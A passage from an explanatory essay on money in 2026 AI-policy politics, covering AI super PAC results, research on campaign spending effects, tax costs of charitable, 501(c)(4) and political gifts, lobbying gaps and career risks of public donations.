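Bores lost on June 23 to Micah Lasher, another state assemblyman, who won 39 percent of the vote. Bores came second, and Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy, was a distant third. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety and promised to pursue the same kind of regulation as Bores. In his victory speech, he told the two AI companies that he would not take his cues from either.

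Leading the Future spent $8.1 million to keep one supporter of AI regulation out of Congress, but the winner also supports regulation. Public First failed too. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that Public First wanted to be able to say it had elected a vocal champion of AI rules.

The money may still have affected the vote. Observers expected Lasher to win, and former mayor Michael Bloomberg spent $10 million backing him. Including Leading the Future's attacks, outside spending against Bores or for Lasher came to about $18 million, close to the $19 million spent for Bores. Without Public First, Bores might have finished much further behind. The attacks may even have helped him, since Michigan Public reported just before the vote that the flood of messages seemed mainly to have raised his profile in a crowded field.

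### The general election

Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. Among contested races, it spent the most supporting Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for Senate in South Carolina. Press reports put its spending on her at $4.8 million, although Gage found only $3.2 million in federal filings. Graham's Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won the election.

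The table gives the results that Gage lists for both networks, leaving out Leading the Future's safe seats.

| Network | Democrats it backed | Republicans it backed |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Won: Jared Moskowitz (Florida's 25th District) | Lost: Darline Graham (South Carolina Senate), Aaron Flint (Montana's 1st), Laurie Buckhout (North Carolina's 1st) |
| Public First | Won: Scott Wiener (California's 11th), Manny Rutinel (Colorado's 8th), Brian Poindexter (Ohio's 7th), Bob Brooks (Pennsylvania's 7th) | Won: Pete Ricketts (Nebraska Senate). Lost: Carlos De La Cruz (Texas's 35th), Rhett Marques (Alabama's 2nd), Scott Singer (Florida's 25th), Alex Mealer (Texas's 9th) |

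Wiener, who wrote two of the best-known state AI bills, won a seat in Congress. He ran in San Francisco, where no Republican was likely to win, so his result is not evidence of the national mood. The other 12 results split almost entirely by party, with all four Democrats winning and seven of the eight Republicans losing, whichever network supported them. In Florida's 25th District, where the networks backed opposing candidates, the Democrat supported by the industry network beat the Republican supported by the safety network.

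Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats in 2026. In *Slow Boring candidates won the midterms*, Yglesias (2026) reviews candidates he had recommended to donors and notes that Democrats did a bit more than four points better than public information had suggested. After such an election, donors who backed Democrats in close races would look wiser than those who backed Republicans, even if no donation had changed a vote. Groups promoting AI had favored Republicans, spending $18.5 million on them and $11 million on Democrats by late October, according to Rouhandeh (2026) in *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*.

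The same caution applies to the year's most impressive record. The general election candidates that Tomorrow Together or Guardrails Alliance opposed all lost, which Gage scores as 11 for 11. That score counts Jon Husted, the Republican senator from Ohio, twice because both groups opposed him. The record therefore covers ten people, nine of them Republicans.

### Why win rates say little

Both networks had strong records before November. A CNBC story on the website of Rep. Lieu's office reports that 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future had backed had won their primaries, one had lost, and two had not yet faced voters. Public First had backed candidates in 11 races, and only Bores had lost.

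A super PAC can easily produce numbers like these without influencing anyone. Suppose it backs 20 candidates who each have a 95 percent chance of winning and five who each have a 50 percent chance. If its money has no effect, it can expect 21.5 wins out of 25, or 86 percent. If its money raises the chances of the last five to 55 percent, which would be a substantial effect, it can expect 21.75 wins, or 87 percent. Nobody could tell these two cases apart by looking at the win rate.

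A spokesman for Fairshake, the crypto industry's super PAC and a model for Leading the Future, said it had backed winners in 86 of 93 races in 2026. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) separates the races by how close they were. Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were favored but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. About half of the $154.5 million Fairshake spent backed losing candidates.

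Counting seats instead of dollars similarly makes a group look more successful. White's *Election results* reports that crypto and AI money spent on primaries achieved its goal in 80 of 88 seats, or 91 percent, but only 72 percent of the dollars went to the winning side.

Leading the Future often chose candidates who were already strong. Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026) reports that the group spent $500,000 in Texas on Jessica Steinmann, who had President Trump's endorsement. The group also pledged $1.5 million to three Republicans in districts that Fox News called reliably Republican. Trump had endorsed two of the three, including Flint, whose Montana seat turned out to be less reliably Republican than it looked. Caroline Welles, who leads a group supporting women running for state legislatures, told Fortune (2026) that campaigns often attract money "because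 they're likely to win, not the other way around".

Spending on opposite sides of a race can also hide its effect. Leading the Future spent $509,000 to help Buckhout win her primary in North Carolina, and Guardrails Alliance later spent $612,000 to defeat her. *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) lists this as a mixed result, which is fair because the outcome would be the same if both sums had worked as intended or if neither had any effect. Public First's $960,000 for Marques is also hard to classify, because it helped him win a primary in Alabama, but he then lost to a Democrat in a district that legislators had redrawn to favor Republicans.

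### What research on campaign spending finds

Economists and political scientists have tried to avoid these problems by studying races where something other than a candidate's strength determined the spending, or by randomly choosing who sees a message.

*Using Repeat Challengers to Estimate the Effect of Campaign Spending* (Levitt, 1994) compared House elections in which the same two candidates faced each other more than once. The candidates' talent and the character of the district stayed roughly the same, so a change in spending was more likely to explain a change in the vote. An extra $100,000 (about $250,000 today) gained a candidate about a third of a percentage point. Earlier studies had found effects around ten times as large for challengers, largely because they had not fully separated the effect of money from the effect of the strength of the candidates who attracted it.

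Field experiments on persuasion support the same conclusion for general elections. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2018) combined 40 experiments in which campaigns randomly chose which voters to contact, mostly by mail, by phone or at the door, and added nine new ones. In both sets, the average effect on whom people voted for was zero. Most voters in a general election already know which party they prefer, and a leaflet rarely changes their preference.

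Television advertising may do a little better, at least briefly. In 2006 Texas governor Rick Perry's campaign let researchers randomly choose when its ads would start in each media market and how many would run. *How Large and Long-lived Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?* (Gerber, Gimpel, Green and colleagues, 2011) found that the ads moved voters strongly toward Perry but that most of the effect soon disappeared. *The Small Effects of Political Advertising* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020) reports 59 experiments in which some of 34,000 people saw ads from the 2016 presidential campaign. On average an ad changed a candidate's rating by 0.05 points on a five-point scale and vote choice by 0.7 percentage points, though the vote choice estimate is too uncertain to rule out no effect.

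These results are discouraging for anyone planning to spend $4.8 million on a Senate race, but most AI money went to primaries, where the evidence is more encouraging. Kalla and Broockman found that campaigns could persuade people in primaries and ballot measures, where party labels don't help voters choose. They had far fewer experiments of this kind, so the size of the effect is uncertain. *The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections* (Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw, 2022) compared places with different amounts of advertising, including neighboring counties in different media markets, and found much larger effects in contests for lower offices than in presidential races. This fits the same explanation, that a message matters more when voters know little about the candidates.

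Voters in the New York primary couldn't rely on party labels, but the race was among the most heavily covered House races in the country. By June, they had heard a great deal about Bores from both sides. If the Texas experiment is a guide, much of the effect of Leading the Future's winter ads would have worn off by then, though voters may have remembered his name for longer.

### Where a small donor's money could matter

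Based on Levitt's estimate, a donor who gives a House candidate the legal maximum of $7,000 could expect to add roughly 0.009 percentage points to the candidate's vote share, or 28 votes in a race with 300,000 voters. House races almost never have margins that small, so the gift would matter mainly as one of several hundred such gifts.

The research suggests looking for a contest where voters do not know the candidates, party labels do not decide the result and total spending is low. Open primaries fit best, especially before large outside groups start spending. A $3,500 gift to Bores's campaign would have been less than one five-thousandth of what super PACs spent for him. If a candidate in a state legislative primary expects to raise $200,000 in all, the same gift, where state law allows it, would be 1.75 percent of the budget.

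State legislatures have also produced most AI law. Jenkins (2026) notes in *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* that states have led on AI regulation for three years while Trump has pushed to override them. But small donors will be competing with tech companies in these races. Meta is funding super PACs in Texas and California, and Google has joined Meta in backing one that focuses on the California legislature.

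A close general election for the House is a weaker choice than it seems, because both parties will spend heavily on it and few voters are open to persuasion. A safe seat is an even weaker choice if the aim is to change who wins.

### Deterrence and silence

Many donors on both sides cared less about particular seats than about how other politicians would react. Kovacevich said the industry was warning legislators that they would become targets if they pushed AI rules without its input. Public First answered that such legislators could count on support. White told Michigan Public that one junior member of Congress would have little influence on AI law, but that a victory could serve as a threat to other candidates.

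That threat brought new money to the other side. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency investment fund, told Curi that he began giving because he didn't want politicians to feel they "can't say anything" about AI. Other donors gave similar reasons and cared less about party or specific policies.

There is little sign that candidates fell silent. After the June primaries, Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) described candidates who favored AI safety rules as "far from silenced". In November, several winners mentioned AI or data centers in their victory speeches (Hendrix, *Democrats Target AI, Data Centers, Elon Musk and Big Tech*, 2026). Sherrod Brown, who won Ohio's Senate seat from Husted, said, "I do not work for data centers." On the same day, local voters sided against data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures.

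This evidence has two weaknesses. First, attacking data centers was popular and carried little political risk for these candidates, and it is not the same as sponsoring a bill to regulate the most capable AI systems. Second, victory speeches come from people who ran and won, so a legislator who quietly dropped an AI bill after seeing $8.1 million spent attacking Bores would not appear in any such list. A better test would compare how many legislators sponsored AI safety bills before and after the attacks began, allowing for the rise in public concern.

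The super PACs often avoided talking about AI. In the Illinois primaries, AI and crypto groups ran ads that only occasionally mentioned their own industries and instead talked about fighting the Trump administration, according to Fortune (2026). A candidate who wins with that kind of help learns that the industry's money can pay for popular messages, but not that voters like its position on AI.

Voters' priorities are hard to determine. Earlier in the year, a survey of more than 6,000 people ranked AI 29th of 39 issues, though it had risen faster than any other. In a November exit poll, 56 percent said AI and data centers were a crucial or major factor in their vote. In *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) note that more people named other factors, such as the cost of living and government corruption, and conclude that AI's effect on the congressional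 results is unclear. They work at the Center for AI Safety, which would have had reason to claim a larger effect.

### Retreat by the industry

Deterrence may have worked better on the industry than on its critics. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5 percent of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Brockman had withdrawn his second $25 million, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that month that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

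Public First's co-leader, Brad Carson, takes some of the credit. Encode reproduces a report in which he calls the Bores race "a tactical defeat" but a "strategic victory", because it showed how much the safety side could raise and pushed OpenAI to distance itself from Leading the Future. He has an interest in saying so after losing a $15 million race. There are other explanations. Curi reports that an internal revolt at OpenAI contributed to Brockman's decision, and Rick Claypool of the watchdog group Public Citizen told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much the public hated data centers. Still, Carson's claim is at least plausible, because a group has less reason to spend if it expects its opponents to match its spending.

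Whatever caused the retreat, it may not last. Leading the Future still has its $20 million and says it is planning for 2028.

### Access

Donors can also spend money to get a hearing from candidates who would have won anyway. This is probably the best explanation for Leading the Future's spending in safe seats, where it had little chance of changing the results. The network has said that AI legislation will need 60 votes in the Senate and therefore a broad coalition, and by September it had supported more than 15 Democrats and more than 25 Republicans.

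There is good experimental evidence that donors get more access. For *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, Kalla and Broockman (2016) worked with a political group that asked 191 congressional offices for meetings with local supporters who had donated to campaigns. The group told only some of the offices, chosen at random, that the supporters were donors. Senior officials were three to four times as likely to attend when they knew they would be meeting donors.

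The experiment involved ordinary campaign donors, so its results may apply more to people who give hard money than to super PACs. It measured meetings, not votes. A donor who wants a legislator to hear the case for an AI safety bill could reasonably value a meeting, but AI companies can get meetings too. Anthropic spent $1.56 million on lobbying in the first quarter of 2026, and OpenAI spent $1.02 million.

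## What an individual's dollar is worth in advocacy and politics

AI companies pay their lobbyists out of business revenue. An individual who wants to support the other side can usually lower their tax bill by giving to a charity, but not by giving to a 501(c)(4) organization, a super PAC or a candidate. Advocacy therefore has to do more good per dollar than charity to be the better choice.

### What a charitable gift costs after tax

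Since 2026, people who itemize (list specific expenses on their tax return instead of taking the standard deduction) can deduct only the part of their charitable giving that exceeds 0.5 percent of their income, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Tax Issues Relating to Charitable Contributions and Organizations* (2026). Someone with an income of $5 million cannot deduct the first $25,000 they give each year.

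Congress also capped the benefit of a deduction at 35 cents on the dollar. The top tax rate is 37 percent, so a deducted dollar used to save the richest taxpayers 37 cents. The Congressional Research Service's *The 2/37ths Limitation on Itemized Deductions* (2026) explains that the law now cuts these taxpayers' itemized deductions by 2/37, so they deduct only 35/37 of each dollar and save 35 cents. The top rate begins at $640,600 of taxable income for a single person and $768,700 for a married couple. A couple with $1 million of taxable income and $100,000 of deductions loses $5,405 of those deductions and pays $2,000 more in tax.

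About nine in ten taxpayers do not itemize. From 2022 to 2025 they could not deduct charitable gifts, though Congress had allowed them a small temporary deduction in 2021. They can now deduct up to $1,000 a year in cash gifts, or $2,000 for a couple filing jointly, according to the IRS's *Topic no. 506, Charitable contributions*. *Charitable Giving After the OBBBA*, a summary by the law firm Taft, notes that gifts of stock or to donor-advised funds do not qualify.

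For an itemizer who makes no other charitable gifts that year, giving X dollars to a charity costs X − r(X − 0.005Y) after federal tax. Y is the donor's income, r is the donor's tax rate up to the 35 percent cap, and 0.005Y is the floor that X must exceed before any of the gift is deductible. If a donor with $5 million of income gives a charity $1 million in cash, $975,000 is deductible, which saves $341,250 at the 35 percent rate and brings the cost to $658,750. For the same cost, the donor could have given $658,750 to a 501(c)(4) organization, with no deduction. To be an equally good use of the donor's money, each dollar given to the 501(c)(4) must do about 1.52 times as much good as a dollar given to the charity (1,000,000 / 658,750).

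The table works out this break-even multiplier for four donors who give cash and make no other charitable gifts.

| Donor | Gift to charity | Federal tax saved | Cost to donor | Break-even multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income of $5 million, itemizes | $1,000,000 | $341,250 | $658,750 | 1.52 |
| Single, income of $400,000, itemizes | $20,000 | $6,300 | $13,700 | 1.46 |
| Income of $3 million, itemizes | $15,000 | $0 | $15,000 | 1 |
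| Single, income of $90,000, does not itemize | $500 | $110 | $390 | 1.28 |

The donor with an income of $3 million gives exactly 0.5 percent of it, so none of the gift is deductible. For anyone at or below this 0.5 percent floor, a gift to a charity costs as much as a gift to a 501(c)(4) organization, and the multiplier is 1. The donor with an income of $90,000 has a higher multiplier because the floor applies only to people who itemize.

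The floor applies to a whole year's giving, so it has no effect on an extra gift from someone who has already passed it. If the donor with $5 million had already given $25,000 to a university, the entire $1 million would be deductible and the multiplier would be 1.54. Donors can also combine several years' gifts. Someone with $3 million of income who gives $15,000 a year for four years deducts nothing, but giving all $60,000 in one of those years saves $15,750 in tax. State income tax deductions, where they exist, can also raise the multiplier.

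### Giving stock

Many AI company employees hold shares that have risen enormously in value, and they owe capital gains tax on the increase if they sell. *Don't Sell Stock to Donate* (jefftk, 2025) gives the example of a San Francisco couple with $200,000 of other income who sell shares with a $10,000 gain and owe $2,810 in federal and state tax. The couple would owe none of that tax if they gave the shares to a charity or a 501(c)(4) organization. If they had held the shares for more than a year, they could also deduct the full value of a gift to a public charity, up to 30 percent of their income each year, compared with 60 percent for cash gifts.

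Political gifts get no such relief. Tax Notes' *Sec. 84 Transfer of appreciated property to political organizations* reproduces the rule, which treats a gift of appreciated shares to a political organization as a sale on the day of the gift. A donor who gives such shares to a candidate's campaign or a super PAC therefore owes the same tax as one who sells them and gives the cash.

A 501(c)(4) organization can sell donated shares tax-free if it does no election work that year. If it does, the tax on election spending and investment income can reach the gain. Colvin, in *Donations of Appreciated Stock to Social Welfare Political*, a 2004 article for tax lawyers, explains that the organization takes over the donor's original cost, so the whole increase counts as its own investment income. Under today's 21 percent rate, a group that sold $1 million of shares that had cost the donor nothing, and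 spent at least that much on elections in the same year, would owe $210,000. Colvin points out that it could avoid the tax by selling the shares in a year with no election spending and using the money the next year. (Gift tax was also a concern when Colvin wrote, but Congress exempted gifts to 501(c)(4) organizations in 2015.)

Suppose the donor with $5 million of income holds shares now worth $1 million that cost almost nothing to buy. Selling them would leave $762,000 after federal tax of 23.8 percent. The table compares each gift with selling the shares and keeping the money.

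| Recipient of the shares | Recipient can spend | Cost to donor | Cost per dollar spent | Multiplier compared with charity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public charity | $1,000,000 | $420,750 | $0.42 | 1 |
| 501(c)(4) organization that only lobbies | $1,000,000 | $762,000 | $0.76 | 1.81 |
| 501(c)(4) organization that owes the full tax on the gain | $790,000 | $762,000 | $0.96 | 2.29 |
| Super PAC | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1.00 | 2.38 |

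The people most likely to have large new fortunes to spend on AI policy therefore have the strongest tax reason to give to charities. To prefer giving to a super PAC, an Anthropic employee with early shares needs to think that a dollar does 2.38 times as much good there as at a charity, compared with 1.52 times for someone who gives cash. The tax rules allow this employee to fund politics but make it much less attractive, which probably helps explain why so much of the money expected from such employees is already in donor-advised funds.

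### The gap in lobbying

The usual argument that a 501(c)(4) dollar clears this bar starts from the gap in federal lobbying spending. In 2025, the AI industry spent more than $100 million, while the leading AI safety 501(c)(4) spent $310,000. The reform group Issue One calculated that eight of the largest technology, AI and social media companies spent $36 million in the first half of that year. That is about $320,000 for each day Congress was in session, slightly more than the leading safety group spent in the whole year. Public Citizen found that more than one in four federal lobbyists were working on AI.

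These figures overstate the gap in some ways. Technology companies lobby on taxes, privacy and antitrust as well as AI, and some of the industry's money supports AI rules. Anthropic, which favors several such rules, spent about five times as much in the first quarter of 2026 as the leading safety group spent in all of 2025. Federal lobbying reports also leave out most of what groups spend on urging the public to contact Congress, which is a large part of Public First Action's work. But even if the safety side spent ten times the reported amount, the industry would outspend it by more than thirty to one.

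A large spending gap does not prove that another dollar would do much good. If legislators responded to each side in proportion to its spending, an extra $100,000 would raise the safety side's share by only a tenth of a percentage point. But if legislators mainly need to hear a competent case from someone they trust, the first few lobbyists matter far more than the next hundred. An extra $310,000 would double the leading safety group's lobbying spending, while the same sum would add 0.3 percent to the industry's.

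The second account seems closer to how Congress works, at least on technical subjects that few members have studied. It also implies that each extra dollar is worth less as safety groups grow. A donor should give more weight to whether a group can afford a second lobbyist than to how much the industry spends in total.

### The fivefold estimate

Some donors think they can do better still by giving to candidates. Zach Stein-Perlman, who advises donors on AI politics, wrote in October 2025 that some opportunities to give to politicians and PACs "seem 5x as impactful as the best c4s". He was replying to *AI policy 501(c)(4) recommendations for individual donors?*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum. He had just said that he felt good about further gifts to two 501(c)(4) organizations, the AI Policy Network and the Secure AI Project, so he was presumably comparing political gifts with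 groups of that quality.

Cash gifts to candidates and to 501(c)(4) organizations cost the donor the same, so taxes don't change the estimate for cash. If the donor gives from shares bought for almost nothing, a political dollar costs 1.31 times as much as a 501(c)(4) dollar, which reduces the estimated advantage of political giving from 5 times to 3.8 times. If the estimate is roughly right, taxes should not determine which kind of gift to make.

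Stein-Perlman did not publish a calculation, a range or a list of candidates. He invited U.S. permanent residents who were considering gifts of $20,000 or more to message him privately. Donors could also request recommendations through a form. It asked for a phone number and a professional reference, which a reader complained about in the comments on *Coming around to political donations*. There may be good reasons for this secrecy, since opponents could use a published list to portray the candidates as controlled by the movement. But people outside the private conversations have only his impression of the opportunities and cannot examine them.

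Donors did make a public case for giving to Alex Bores. On the day Bores announced his campaign, Eric Neyman published *Consider donating to Alex Bores, author of the RAISE Act* and called it "one of the best donation opportunities that I've ever encountered". Neyman thanked Stein-Perlman for comments on a draft. Bores lost, but one race is too little evidence to judge either adviser by, since good bets sometimes lose.

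Donors can also confuse Stein-Perlman's estimate with a different one. *Considerations around career costs of political donations* (2025), an essay for technical people who work on AI safety, estimates that outside spending through super PACs or 501(c)(4) organizations is less than a fifth as effective as a direct gift to the campaign, except in rare cases. That estimate compares two ways of helping the same candidate. Stein-Perlman compared helping a candidate with paying a group to work on policy, a comparison that is much harder to make because the two gifts produce different things.

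For the fivefold figure to hold in a toss-up House race, electing the candidate would have to be worth about $49 million given to a 501(c)(4) organization. By Levitt's estimate, the maximum gift of $7,000 adds about 0.009 percentage points to a House candidate's vote. If the likely vote share has a standard deviation of five points, the gift raises the chance of winning by about 0.07 percentage points, or 1 in 1,400. To do five times as much good as $7,000 given to the organization, the gift must do as much good as $35,000 given there, and $35,000 times 1,400 is $49 million.

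That is far too much for one new member of the House, who has little influence over AI law. But if money moves ten times as many votes in an open primary, the figure falls to about $4.9 million. That is believable for a candidate who has already written a major AI law and would keep working on AI for years. The estimate is therefore plausible for a few unusual candidates in the right kind of race, but not as a general rule about political giving. Contribution limits also mean that it doesn't apply to very large gifts.

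### How little donors can check

Both comparisons depend on knowing which groups do good work, and lobbying is hard for outsiders to judge. Other researchers can read the papers a research group publishes, but a lobbyist may spend months getting one clause into a bill and then have good reason not to publicize it. The Center for AI Policy counted 406 meetings with congressional offices, but that figure doesn't show whether anyone changed their mind.

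Donors therefore tend to favor groups that write about their own work. Michael Dickens, who writes about giving and argued that funders neglect advocacy, named ControlAI as his favorite lobbying organization because it publishes a lot about what it does. ControlAI says it has briefed more than 250 lawmakers in the United States, Britain, Canada and Germany. It was accepting only gifts of $100,000 or more, so most readers of its reports could not donate. Publishing a lot is also weak evidence of influence, since a group could be good at publishing and bad at lobbying, or the reverse.

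This uncertainty is much larger than the tax penalty. A donor might reasonably think that a dollar given to a 501(c)(4) does half as much good as a dollar given to a charity, or ten times as much. The tax penalty raises the break-even point from 1 to 1.52, which changes the decision only for a donor whose best guess falls between those numbers. Most donors would learn more from an hour talking with a congressional aide who has dealt with the group than from refining the tax calculation.

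### Counterspending and the coming money

Opponents can respond to a political gift by spending more themselves. If each dollar given to a safety group leads its opponents to spend another 40 cents, and that spending cancels 40 cents' worth of the group's work, the gift achieves only 60 percent of what it otherwise would. The break-even multiplier for the donor with $5 million then rises from 1.52 to 2.53. Nobody knows how much opponents actually spend in response to each dollar, but the amount is probably close to zero for a $500 gift and much higher for a super PAC's first million in a contested race.

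The problem could grow as AI companies go public and their employees can sell their shares. In *The Flood*, an essay written after the New York primary, the AI policy writer Anton Leicht expects many people who care about AI safety to become very rich and spend part of the money on politics. He thinks this money could do a great deal of good before the 2028 presidential election, but he worries that only a handful of organizations in Washington are ready to take it, and that these share a narrow view of tactics.

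Leicht's main example is the Great American AI Act, a draft of nearly 300 pages by Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte. It would have enacted a federal version of the strictest state laws on frontier AI and strengthened the government's center for AI standards. In return, it would have overridden many state AI laws. He thinks a movement concerned with catastrophic risk could reasonably have disagreed about that bargain, but the leading groups rejected it outright. Americans for Responsible Innovation ran ads against Trahan, one of which ended with images of a candlelight vigil for dead children.

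Leicht attributes this to two choices. The groups believe they can get a better deal later than any offered now. They have also allied themselves with labor unions, child safety groups and populists, most of whom would never trade away state laws for narrow rules on frontier AI. Leicht calls neither choice unreasonable. But if every donor gives to the same few groups, all the money funds the same strategy, and a legislator who wants a different bargain finds no one to support it.

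Concentration also makes counterspending easier. When a few connected organizations represent AI safety, opponents can raise money against them by name, and every race they enter becomes a contest over AI. Leicht argues that opponents can cancel much of the benefit with a fraction of the money. In the Bores race, Leading the Future spent far less than Public First and still got the result it wanted, Bores's defeat, though he might have lost anyway.

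Leicht proposes instead a set of separate organizations that appeal to different politicians, including national security conservatives, pro-technology moderates and left-wing populists. These take time to build because each needs experienced staff, a reputation in Washington and tested messages. He therefore wants future donors to say now which causes they will fund, so that organizers can start before the money arrives. In the meantime, he wants established funders to find and seed the new groups.

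Defenders of the present approach reply that Democrats will lead on technology regulation and cannot build a majority against labor and child safety groups, so donors should unite behind one strategy. Leicht takes this seriously but doubts that spending even more money on hard-fought races achieves much. He thinks it is cheaper to get politicians to care about AI safety in the first place, and that each group needs only enough money to win over a few politicians. He admits some bias, since he liked the Trahan-Obernolte draft.

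Leicht argues persuasively that putting so much money into one strategy is dangerous, but less persuasively that there is a general shortage of places to give. Public First Action took in $20 million in ten days, although receiving money is much easier than using it well. In late 2025, Stein-Perlman still favored giving to the AI Policy Network even though he believed it already had funding for most of 2026, and several smaller groups were also asking for money. The main shortage is of organizations that could each spend tens of millions of dollars sensibly and that disagree with one another about tactics.

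A donor of ordinary means has a reason to give soon. Once thousands of newly rich employees are looking for groups to fund, a small group that now depends on $20,000 gifts may be able to replace one easily. A gift that helps such a group hire its first experienced lobbyist in 2027 could also make the employees' later donations more useful.

### Jobs that a public gift can cost

Contributions to candidates and PACs are public, and a future employer in government can look them up. This matters in AI safety because some potential donors also have technical knowledge that government agencies need. The essay on career costs is by someone with a technical background who talked to about seven people in policy. Its evidence consists of anecdotes and educated guesses, but it is more specific than anything else available.

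The career risk of donating depends mostly on the type of job. About 4,000 federal jobs are political appointments, such as agency heads and their senior advisers, and the White House screens candidates for loyalty. In one story in the essay, someone lost a fairly important appointment because of a $25 gift to Hillary Clinton years earlier. Some congressional offices and think tanks also check donations. The other 2.4 million or so federal jobs are in the civil service, where screening by political donations is illegal. The author suspects that the Trump administration does some screening anyway, and estimates that giving more than $10,000 to Democrats currently makes it about 20 percent harder to get a civil service job. Donations seem to matter less for engineers than for people applying to lead an office.

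Even tiny political donations can appear in public records. *Consider not donating under $100 to political candidates* reports that people have ruled themselves out of AI policy jobs with gifts of less than $10. A campaign doesn't have to name donors who give it $200 or less in total, but platforms that pass donations on to candidates, such as ActBlue for Democrats, report small ones too. A $3 gift can therefore do much of the harm to a donor's career that a large one would, while doing almost nothing for the candidate.

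Giving to both parties does not make a donor look neutral. According to one essay, someone who had given to one party would need to give about five times as much to the other and have a convincing story about changing sides. A spouse's donations can count too, although less. But open ties to effective altruism or AI safety may currently be a bigger obstacle than party, according to the same essay, so a well-known safety researcher gains less by staying off donor lists.

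Stein-Perlman, who reposted the essay but did not write it, added that for almost everyone the good done by a large gift far outweighs the personal downside. He made an exception for people who have not given to Democrats before and might really work in a Republican administration. He also suggested that people planning to give Democrats less than $1,000 consider giving either nothing or more than that. This advice makes sense because much of the personal damage comes with the first dollar, while the benefit grows with the size of the gift.

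A gift to a 501(c)(4) organization carries little of this risk because the organization usually does not have to name its donors. Privacy is therefore part of the difference between these gifts and political gifts, which are public.

### Three donors

Suppose someone earning $90,000 has $500 to give and does not itemize. Giving it to a charity costs this donor $390 after tax, while giving it to a 501(c)(4) organization costs the full $500, so the 501(c)(4) must do 1.28 times as much good to match the charity. The $110 difference is too small to matter much. Giving the $500 to a House candidate would win the candidate about two votes, by the estimate above, and the donation would stay on the public record permanently. The essay on career costs advises people who would give less than $500 a year not to make political donations, and this donor barely reaches that threshold.

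The $500 helps most where the number of donors matters as well as the amount. The Secure AI Project wants individual donors for that reason, and a charity close to the one-third threshold in the public support test can use small gifts to keep its public charity status. If neither applies, the donor can ignore the tax rules and give to whichever organization seems best. A donor who is sure they will never want a government job could also consider giving to a candidate in a state legislative primary, where $500 is a noticeable part of a small campaign's budget.

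An unmarried engineer who earns $400,000, has $20,000 to give and may want a government job faces a harder choice. A dollar given to a 501(c)(4) organization or a candidate must do 1.46 times as much good as a dollar given to a charity to make up for the lost tax deduction. Because of contribution limits, the engineer would also have to split the money among at least three candidates to give it all to campaigns. But the decision depends mainly on which job the engineer might want and how far to trust the fivefold estimate.

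If the estimate is right, $20,000 given to candidates does as much good as $100,000 given to the best 501(c)(4) organizations, a gain of $80,000. Suppose the engineer has a 10 percent chance of seeking a civil service job under a Republican president and would be sure to get it without the gift, but giving to Democrats lowers the chance of being hired by a fifth. The gift then carries a 2 percent chance of losing the job. The engineer should still make the gift unless holding that job would do more good than $4 million given to those organizations. For a political appointment, where the gift might rule the engineer out completely, the threshold falls to $800,000. If political gifts are only twice as good, the thresholds fall to $1 million and $200,000.

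Few junior technical jobs would pass the $4 million threshold, but a senior appointment at an agency that tests AI models could well be worth more than $800,000 of lobbying. An engineer who hopes for such a post should give the $20,000 to a 501(c)(4) organization, where it stays private. There is also little harm in waiting to give to a candidate, since the next general election for Congress is almost two years away and a donation can't be taken off the record. If the engineer would work only for Republicans, giving to Republican candidates who take AI risk seriously avoids most of the problem.

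A donor with $5 million of income and $1 million to give has more choices and can find out more. Advisers who talk only to people giving $20,000 will talk to this donor, as will organizations that accept only $100,000 or more. Federal limits keep this donor from putting much into the most promising campaigns. Giving the maximum to ten candidates would take $70,000, leaving $930,000. A super PAC could accept all of the remainder, but if outside spending is less than a fifth as effective as a direct gift, and direct gifts are five times as good as 501(c)(4) gifts, then the super PAC is no better than a good 501(c)(4) organization. Stein-Perlman's estimate covered some PACs as well as candidates, so he might not accept that conclusion. A donor who is neither a citizen nor a permanent resident can't give to candidates or super PACs.

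For most of the $1 million, then, the choice is between a charity and a 501(c)(4) organization. The 501(c)(4) must do 1.52 times as much good as the charity if the donor gives cash, and 1.81 times as much if the donor gives shares acquired for almost nothing. If the donor thinks it does, giving shares still costs less than giving cash. Ideally, the shares would go to a group that only lobbies, or be given in a year when the group does no election work.

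Leicht's argument matters for choosing among 501(c)(4) organizations. Another $1 million would add about 1 percent to what Public First Action has raised. It could instead fund more than half a year of work by a new group the size of the Center for AI Policy, which needed at least $1.6 million a year. Two or three donors who agreed on a policy could keep such a group going until the 2028 primaries, though they would be risking their money on a staff with no record in Washington.
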